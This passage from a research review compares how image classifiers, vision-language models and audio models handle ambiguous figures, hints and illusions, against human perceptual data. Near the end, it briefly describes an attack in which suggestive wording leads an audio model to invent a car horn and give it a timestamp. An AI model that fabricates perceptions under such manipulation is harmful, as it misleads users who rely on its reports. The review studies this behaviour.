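Two older studies come closer to modelling perceptual set. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, a 2017 paper, describes a test similar to Bruner and Minturn's broken-B experiment. The network learned from 50 handwritten and 50 printed characters, all either B or 13. It first classified an ambiguous handwritten character as a B. Adding a printed 13 changed the classification, and feedback from the higher layer also moved the network's representation of the handwriting towards 13. This was a toy example with one test character.

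In *Attentional Neural Network* (2014), a top-down signal specified which digit a network should look for in a cluttered image. The signal helped the network remove the clutter but also biased it toward finding that digit, an effect the paper calls "see what you want to see". For single digits, further rounds of processing mostly confirmed the initial bias. The paper suggests that this bias is a side effect of being able to clean up a noisy scene.

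### Image classifiers and mixed pictures

Most networks that recognise images are feedforward. Activity passes once from the pixels to a list of probabilities, one for each category, and nothing flows back. Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, compared people with two such networks, VGG19 and ResNet. They averaged the pixels of two photographs and showed the mixtures to people online for a tenth of a second. People typed what they had seen. (Half of the 600 participants saw a different kind of mixture.)

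The researchers counted a network as recognising a photograph if any of its top five categories for the mixture was also among its top five for that photograph alone. They repeated the analysis with the top two categories, and with noise added just before the final probabilities.

| Recognised | People | VGG19, top five | VGG19, top two | VGG19, top five with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 70.5% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
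| Both | 6.0% | 17.4% | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Neither | 23.2% | 6.0% | 21.4% | 20.6% |

Gruber and colleagues conclude that a feedforward network, without top-down influence, can explain why one image suppresses the other. The table supports a weaker claim. Exclusive reporting means naming only one of the interpretations that a stimulus supports, and it can happen even if the other has not vanished. The second photograph's category may have ranked sixth out of 1,000. How often the network recognised both photographs depended heavily on the threshold the researchers chose, and they chose the noise level that made its results best match the human ones.

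When people and the network each recognised one photograph, it was the same one 79% of the time. Edge strength was the best single predictor for both, correctly predicting 74% of human choices and 77% of the network's. If edges were all they had in common, we would expect them to agree about 63% of the time (0.74 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23), so they probably share other sensitivities. But contrast mattered more for people and colourfulness more for the network.

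In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) had people and eight classifiers label 300 pictures as a duck or a rabbit. An image generator had made the pictures from different blends of the descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit". People switched from duck to rabbit near the middle of the range. The classifiers were biased towards the rabbit and mostly switched more abruptly. CORnet, whose design borrows from the brain's recurrent connections, was not much more like people than the others. The bias may come from the pictures as much as from the classifiers, because an equal blend of the descriptions may not produce a picture halfway between a duck and a rabbit.

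A classifier that gives a picture a 60% probability of being a rabbit will give it the same probability every time. To compare the classifiers with people, Hu and colleagues therefore had to turn each probability into a series of answers by random sampling.

### What a feedforward classifier lacks

An ordinary classifier's output doesn't depend on its recent activity, so showing it a duck first doesn't affect its response to the duck-rabbit that follows. It also has no dominance durations, the periods for which one interpretation lasts, to measure. Drawing answers at random from its output would produce something like reversals, but each draw would be independent of the last, so the shortest phases would be the most common. The output itself is more like a posterior distribution over interpretations than a percept, because the classifier doesn't settle on one of them.

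Feedback would supply part of what is missing. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) notes that networks that interpret an image by modelling how it could have arisen were still rare in computer vision. *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) added predictive-coding feedback to image classifiers and found it useful in noisy conditions, but left the effects of expectation to future work. The hand-wired cube network shows that feedback alone may only make a network settle on one interpretation, and that to alternate it also needs something that eventually destabilizes that interpretation.

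Recent models of reversals still tend to build in the alternation. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) simulates binocular rivalry with a term that works like fatigue. Its percepts last 2.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.55 times the mean, which is close to human rivalry. In Varma's model, the drawing creates two fixed stable states, and only noise can move the system between them. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes a recurrent network that is trained on the Necker cube and whose output then alternates between the cube's two views, but the network's design comes from equations for an oscillating system. A network in *aSTDP* (2022) with four input and eight hidden neurons may come closest to alternating without being trained to. It learned four separate patterns and began to oscillate when it received two of them at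 once.

It would be more informative to train a large recurrent network only to recognise objects in video, where objects usually persist from one moment to the next, and then show it an unchanging ambiguous figure. If its interpretation alternated, adaptation or something like it would have emerged because it helped the network recognise objects. Testing expectation would also require a way to tell the network to expect, for example, a duck. A standard classifier has no input for this, but a vision-language model takes text along with the image.

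## Vision-language models shown ambiguous pictures

The language part of a vision-language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as long lists of numbers. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that several researchers have used, resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision network called CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also includes information about the area around the patch. A small connecting network converts these lists into the same form as word tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question and calculates the probability of each possible next token in the answer.

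LLaVA is designed to encode the picture with CLIP, which never receives the question, so a hint in the question can change only what the language model does with the encoding. Pylyshyn argued that people's early vision is similarly unaffected by their beliefs.

### The first broad test

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, tested 12 models from six families on 29 ambiguous pictures. They gave each model two labels for a picture, such as "two faces" and "a vase", and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. In their example, the log probabilities were −7.8 for the faces and −4.5 for the vase. The vase was therefore about 27 times as probable (e^3.3), with 96% of the two labels' combined probability.

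Most models clearly preferred one interpretation, though the Idefics models and the larger LLaVA-1.5 were more balanced. Averaged across all 12 models, the preferences were milder, at 64% for the two faces, 62% for the cube seen from above, 61% for the duck and 51% for the young woman, partly because the models disagreed with one another. Two versions of BLIP-2 had learned from the same pictures and captions but used different language models, and their preferences correlated at only 0.52. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the language model strongly influences the interpretation.

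Three versions of CLIP had exactly the same preferences, even though one was trained on a different and much larger set of pictures. The researchers think this suggests that the networks' design matters more than their training, but an error in the analysis seems at least as likely.

The researchers also made 121 altered versions of each picture. Changing the brightness, colour or resolution had little effect on most models, while rotation had a much larger effect, especially on the duck-rabbit. The wording of the labels also mattered. When synonyms replaced the original labels, the average probability of the duck rose from 61% to 81% and that of the young woman from 51% to 78%. In a picture that can be seen as a grimacing face or a beggar, the probability of the face rose from 26% to 94% when "panhandler" replaced "beggar".

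The researchers suggest that "panhandler" lost because it is a less familiar word. If so, the change is not evidence of how the model interpreted the picture. A rare word has a low probability whatever the picture contains, just as a person may avoid a word they seldom use. Comparing labels therefore mixes the interpretation with the readiness to give a particular answer, which experiments on people try to keep separate.

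The models agreed poorly with people, but one of the two comparisons is weak. The weak one relied on three students, who said which interpretation of each picture they saw first. Only 11% of their answers for the Necker cubes were "from above", although most observers see the cube that way first. The other comparison used eight versions of the vase-faces figure that 70 people had judged in an earlier study. People favoured the vase in two versions where the faces formed a continuous background, but the models did not. People favoured the faces mainly when something broke up the uniform areas of the profiles, whereas the models favoured them even when those areas were uniform.

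### Rotation, a red circle and a hint about Easter

Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, examined fewer pictures in more depth. MLLM stands for "multimodal large language model", another name for a vision-language model. The researchers used five LLaVA models and repeated the main behavioural tests on four others. They showed the models a well-known version of the duck-rabbit and 50 new pictures from an image generator, each of which looked like a duck's head in one orientation and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. For comparison, they made pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side and pictures of either animal alone.

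The prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word." The researchers supplied the start of the answer, "I see a", and measured the probability of the next token. This let them obtain a graded measure of preference without collecting many answers.

All five LLaVA models favoured the duck when the duck-rabbit was upright, but favoured the rabbit when it was rotated slightly. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 generated pictures had a clear balance point, an angle at which the duck and the rabbit were equally probable. Rotating the pictures of two animals did not reverse the models' preference in this way.

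Adding a small red circle to the picture also shifted the models' answers. The LLaVA models favoured the rabbit more when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and the duck more when it was near the duck's beak. These areas roughly match where people look when they see each animal. This is only limited evidence of a parallel with the finding by Wolf and colleagues that people's gaze can bias what they report. All five LLaVA models use the same type of CLIP network, which other researchers have found to be sensitive to red circles, and the pattern was less consistent in the other four models.

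Some verbal hints gave the animal's first letter ("It starts with 'r'."), and others gave a related fact ("It's terrestrial." or "It's Easter."). Both kinds shifted the answer towards the intended animal, but the first-letter hints worked better. The Easter hint raised the probability of a rabbit, consistent with the study in which more people saw a rabbit on Easter Sunday than in October. Another model, SmolVLM, hardly responded to hints.

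The same hints had almost no effect when the picture showed only the other animal. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the letter hints raised the probability of the intended animal to 23–43% for ambiguous pictures, but only to 3–5% for these controls. Takatsuki and colleagues conclude that a hint biases the competition between interpretations the picture supports, rather than simply making the model repeat a suggested label.

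The controls show that a hint cannot overcome clear evidence, but a simple bias towards a word could produce the same numbers. Suppose a hint multiplies the odds of the answer "rabbit" by nine. It would raise a probability of 10% to 50%, but a probability of 0.5% to only about 4%. A prior in Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the same way, so the controls do not show whether the hint affects the interpretation or the choice of words.

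Two details suggest that words are at least part of the explanation. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the hint "It starts with 'd'" moved probability mostly to other animals with that initial, such as deer, dog and donkey, rather than to the duck. "It's not Easter" did not reverse the bias towards the rabbit, as if mentioning Easter mattered more than negating it. Some other negations did work, such as "It's not avian", which often shifted the answer away from the bird.

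### Naming one animal

To study exclusive reporting, the researchers followed the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and calculated how much of the probability went to naming one animal and how much to naming several. For the generated pictures near their balance points, about 10% went to naming several animals in the smaller LLaVA-1.5, and at most 3% in the other four LLaVA models. For the pictures of two animals side by side, the figure was at least 98% in all five, so the models can list two animals when the picture shows two.

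People also see the duck-rabbit as one animal at a time, but they can easily say "a duck or a rabbit", whereas the models tend to name only one animal in their answers. This tendency is fairly easy to weaken. Adding "There are two animals." to the prompt raised the share of answers naming more than one animal to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, though three of the nine models hardly changed.

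Takatsuki and colleagues suspected that the models name one animal because they treat the figure as one object. When asked how many objects were in the picture, the LLaVA models gave "1" a probability of at least 0.88 for the duck-rabbit and the ambiguous generated pictures, and gave "2" a probability of at least 0.87 for the real pairs. A more informative test used a figure-ground picture in which the light and dark areas form a raven and a bear.

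| Model | Probability of "1" object | Probability of "2" objects | Share for naming both animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0% |

The three models that were less sure of a single object often named both animals, while the two surer models never did. Five models are too few to establish a relationship, but the pattern makes sense because the raven and the bear occupy different areas of this picture, so naming both is reasonable. In the duck-rabbit, by contrast, the same lines form both the bill and the ears.

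### What happens inside the model

With the smaller LLaVA-1.5, Takatsuki and colleagues could come close to removing the evidence for one animal and seeing how the answer changed, which an experimenter cannot do with a person. Its language model passes the tokens through 32 layers. The researchers took the numbers for each image token at each layer and checked which word they would give if the model had to output one at that point. Some image tokens gave "bird" and others "rabbit". When the researchers set the tokens for one animal to zero, the probability of that answer fell almost to nothing.

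Evidence for both animals therefore reaches the language model at the same time, in different image tokens. Rotating the picture or adding the red circle changed how many tokens carried evidence for each animal, and the final answer roughly followed this balance. This is like changing the stimulus input to one side of the competition model.

A hint doesn't change the picture, so it has to work differently. In each layer, a token can collect information from earlier tokens. The model compares the token's query, a list of numbers, with a key belonging to each earlier token. The better the match, the more information the token collects from that earlier one. The researchers expected a hint to change the queries so that the model collected more of the evidence for the rabbit. A person who expects a rabbit and attends to its mouth would be doing something similar.

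To test this, they ran the model with an informative hint but replaced the queries to the image tokens with those from a run with the useless hint "It starts with 'x'." If the hint worked through the queries, this should have removed most of its effect, but the changed queries accounted for only about 3% of the effect. Most of the information from the hint instead passed through the text, from the hint to the last token before the answer, mainly in layers 15 to 20.

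This is good evidence against the hint redirecting attention to different parts of the picture, but the reported swaps used letter hints. Knowing that an answer starts with "r" restricts the choice of words whatever the picture shows, so it is not surprising that such a hint works on the text side. The hint "It's Easter." gives no letter, and it would be useful to know whether its smaller effect also bypasses the queries.

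In the last experiment, the researchers looked for a link between counting objects and naming one animal. They replaced image tokens from the ambiguous picture, one at a time, with tokens from a picture of two animals. They measured whether each swap made the answer "2" more likely than "1", and "and" more likely than a full stop after the first animal. A few tokens did both, and most of these were not the tokens that indicated either animal.

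It is not yet clear whether the models name one animal because they count one object. A token from a picture of two animals may carry evidence of a second animal, which would affect both answers. Most of the important tokens did not point to an animal, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since they could carry the evidence in some other form. In one of the five models, some tokens had a large effect on "and" but little on the count, so counting cannot be the only factor.

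### A changed percept or a changed report?

Experiments on people assume that the percept forms before the answer and is separate from it. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rise in the later layers and still compete at the output. The analysis found no earlier stage at which one interpretation had won, unlike in the hand-wired network for the Necker cube. The letter hints therefore seem to bias the answer rather than change the percept. Takatsuki and colleagues compare only reports, not perceptual experience.

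Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, reaches a compatible conclusion by examining the output of CLIP in LLaVA-1.6 before the language model processes it. Agate used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Agate used unambiguous pictures to identify 15 features for each interpretation, such as 15 for ducks and 15 for rabbits. In 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures, the features for both interpretations were active, which suggests that the model selects one of them later.

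The test for "active" was lenient, however. Rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level in pictures of ducks, a threshold that about half of plain duck pictures would also pass. The result for the vase-faces figures (7 of 16) is therefore no better than chance. The results for the duck-rabbits (12 of 12) and the Necker cubes (13 of 14) are much more convincing.

Agate also compared an open question with a two-option one. Asked what was in the image, LLaVA-1.6 described one Necker cube all 40 times without saying which way it faced, in phrases such as "a wireframe drawing of a cube". Its answers split almost evenly when it was asked whether the cube was seen from above or from below. Agate relates this to the philosopher Wittgenstein's distinction between seeing a picture and seeing it as something. But the second question left little room for an answer other than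 the two offered, so the split doesn't show that the model had interpreted the cube either way before being asked.

Agate then strengthened the rabbit features directly. At the highest strength, the model described 4 of 12 duck-rabbits as rabbits, compared with 2 at the lowest. For the drawings that can be seen as a young or old woman, the same method never led the model to describe her as either. Agate concludes that the language side limits the model. Another possibility is that captions often leave out a person's age. Panagopoulou and colleagues also found that few models mentioned age.

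Because of LLaVA's design, any effect of wording must arise after CLIP, its image encoder. It would be interesting to compare LLaVA with a model such as InstructBLIP, in which the question influences what information the model extracts from the picture.

An indirect question could also help. The duck and the rabbit face opposite ways, so an experimenter could tell the model that it is Easter and then ask which way the animal is facing instead of what it is. If the hint changed only which animal the model named, the answer should stay the same. The experimenter would first have to check that the model can judge direction in unambiguous pictures of animals.

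### Memorised figures

The famous figures and explanations of them are common online, so a model might describe the duck-rabbit as people do because it has learned the explanation. To test for this kind of recall, Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, made non-illusory look-alikes of ten well-known illusions. One was an ordinary duck, with the question "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" Another showed two lines that looked unequal because they were unequal.

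GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models in the test, described most of the look-alikes as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also described some very simple control pictures as illusions. The five weaker models made this mistake less often, but mainly because their answers were poor throughout. A correct description of an illusion is therefore weak evidence that a model has processed the picture as a person would.

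Takatsuki and colleagues' main defence against this objection is the generated pictures, which no model could have memorised. The rotation, the hints and the preference for naming one animal all had similar effects with these pictures and with the famous drawing. Also, none of the tested models called the duck-rabbit an illusion when asked to describe it.

Another AI model chose the 50 new pictures by labelling the animal in the duck view and in the rabbit view, but it did not label them at the angles in between, where the main results come from. The researchers also don't report showing the pictures to people, so we don't know whether people would see the in-between versions as a duck and a rabbit in alternation, as a strange hybrid or as neither. Hu and colleagues did have people judge their generated pictures, and they also made a series from elephant to rabbit. The classifiers were biased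 on that series too, though less than with ducks and rabbits, so the size of the bias depends partly on the pair of animals.

### Newer and larger models

The LLaVA models are small and no longer recent, so it is unclear whether these results apply to the leading models of 2026. The closest test is *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), which showed 25 newly drawn illusions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without extended reasoning, and collected 460,800 answers. It excluded ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer, but it did test how statements affected the models' answers.

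The models almost always ignored the illusion when asked which of two lines was actually longer. But they mostly gave the answer that people give when asked which line looked longer, even after reading that the lines were equal. The question "Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages the models to choose a line, so Watanabe also drew reversed versions, in which the illusion should favour the other line. Sonnet with reasoning followed the illusion in 85% of the answers that chose a side, while Haiku without reasoning was close to chance.

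In another condition, the models received a false statement, for example that the bottom line was slightly longer when the illusion favoured the top one. On the illusions, 81% to 87% of the answers that chose a side still followed the illusion. On control drawings, where nothing favoured either side, about 84% of such answers from Sonnet followed the statement. The statement thus strongly influenced answers when the picture gave no reason to choose a side, but had little influence when it did. The hints had roughly the same effect on the LLaVA models.

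Memorisation remains a problem because, for five figures, the models gave the usual answer even when Watanabe had removed whatever causes the illusion. When the notched discs of the Kanizsa triangle faced outwards, so that no triangle should appear, the models still reported one in at least 90% of answers. Watanabe also acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. If so, a difference between their answers about how a drawing looks and how it is could come from their training text.

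Larger collections of ambiguous pictures now exist, including AmbiBench, a 2026 set of 2,238 images. Agate, which describes the set, also reports that strengthening parts of a small model that seemed to help it switch between interpretations raised its accuracy from 29% to 42%. This tests whether a model can find an interpretation, not whether a hint selects one. Nobody seems to have repeated the Easter and red-circle experiments on a leading model.

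### No reversals over time

None of these experiments produced anything like a reversal. LLaVA encodes the picture once, and the encoding doesn't change after that. Asking again or choosing tokens more randomly can change the answer, but Takatsuki and colleagues regard this as a new draw from the same information. As with a classifier, there is no dominance duration to measure.

They suggest testing models that can zoom in on parts of a picture or crop it before answering. Such a model could collect its own new evidence, somewhat like the simulated observer of Novicky and colleagues, which moved its gaze between the corners of the Necker cube. If the model's interpretation alternated, researchers could check whether the alternation resulted from the parts of the picture it had selected.

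Another suggestion is to show the rotated duck-rabbits in order, first clockwise and then anticlockwise, to see whether earlier pictures affect the interpretation of later ones. Because earlier pictures and answers can remain available to a vision-language model within a conversation, it could stay with the duck merely by repeating its last answer. To rule this out, the questions would have to change between pictures so that the same interpretation required different words, much as Chambers and Pressnitzer varied the order of their tones.

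### Audio models and ambiguous sound

Kim, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, compared ten models that take sound instead of pictures with 20 human listeners on ten auditory illusions. Their index is the share of answers that match what people usually hear minus the share that match the physical sound. People score 1 by definition, and a model that always described the physical sound would score −1.

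Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.48 on three illusions that depend mainly on acoustics and 0.39 on seven that also draw on knowledge of speech or music, such as hearing a complete word when noise has replaced part of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that expectations learned from language and music make the model's answers more human-like. That is plausible, but the model was right on only 54% of the ordinary control sounds for these seven illusions, and guessing would give 45%. Always choosing the most common answer would also have scored an average of 0.80 across all ten illusions, compared with 0.46 for the best model.

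The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. With new wording, the average score of one model, Qwen2-Audio, fell from −0.30 to −0.90. All 20 listeners had absolute pitch, which is unusual. The benchmark includes Shepard tones, but it does not test whether a hint or a preceding tone changes how a model interprets an ambiguous step.

Wording can even lead a model to report sounds that are absent. In an example from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a woman in a recording wonders whether a car horn has just sounded, although there was only music. The model described a loud horn and, when asked when it appeared, placed it from 8 to 12 seconds into the recording. In the picture controls of Takatsuki and colleagues, by contrast, a hint could not make a model report an animal that the picture did not show. A question that assumes a sound occurred may influence a model more than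 a hint about Easter does, and music may also be easier to mistake for a horn than a clear drawing of a duck is for a rabbit.

Sine-wave speech would be a good way to test expectation in audio models. Many people start to hear the words only after learning the message. According to *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), people can understand sine-wave speech but AI systems cannot, which makes it useful for telling the two apart online. An experimenter could give a model a sentence and then ask whether a sine-wave recording contains that sentence or a similar one of the same length. If the model did better than chance but could not transcribe the recording without the sentence, the text would have helped it use information in the sound. A tendency to repeat the sentence could not explain that result.
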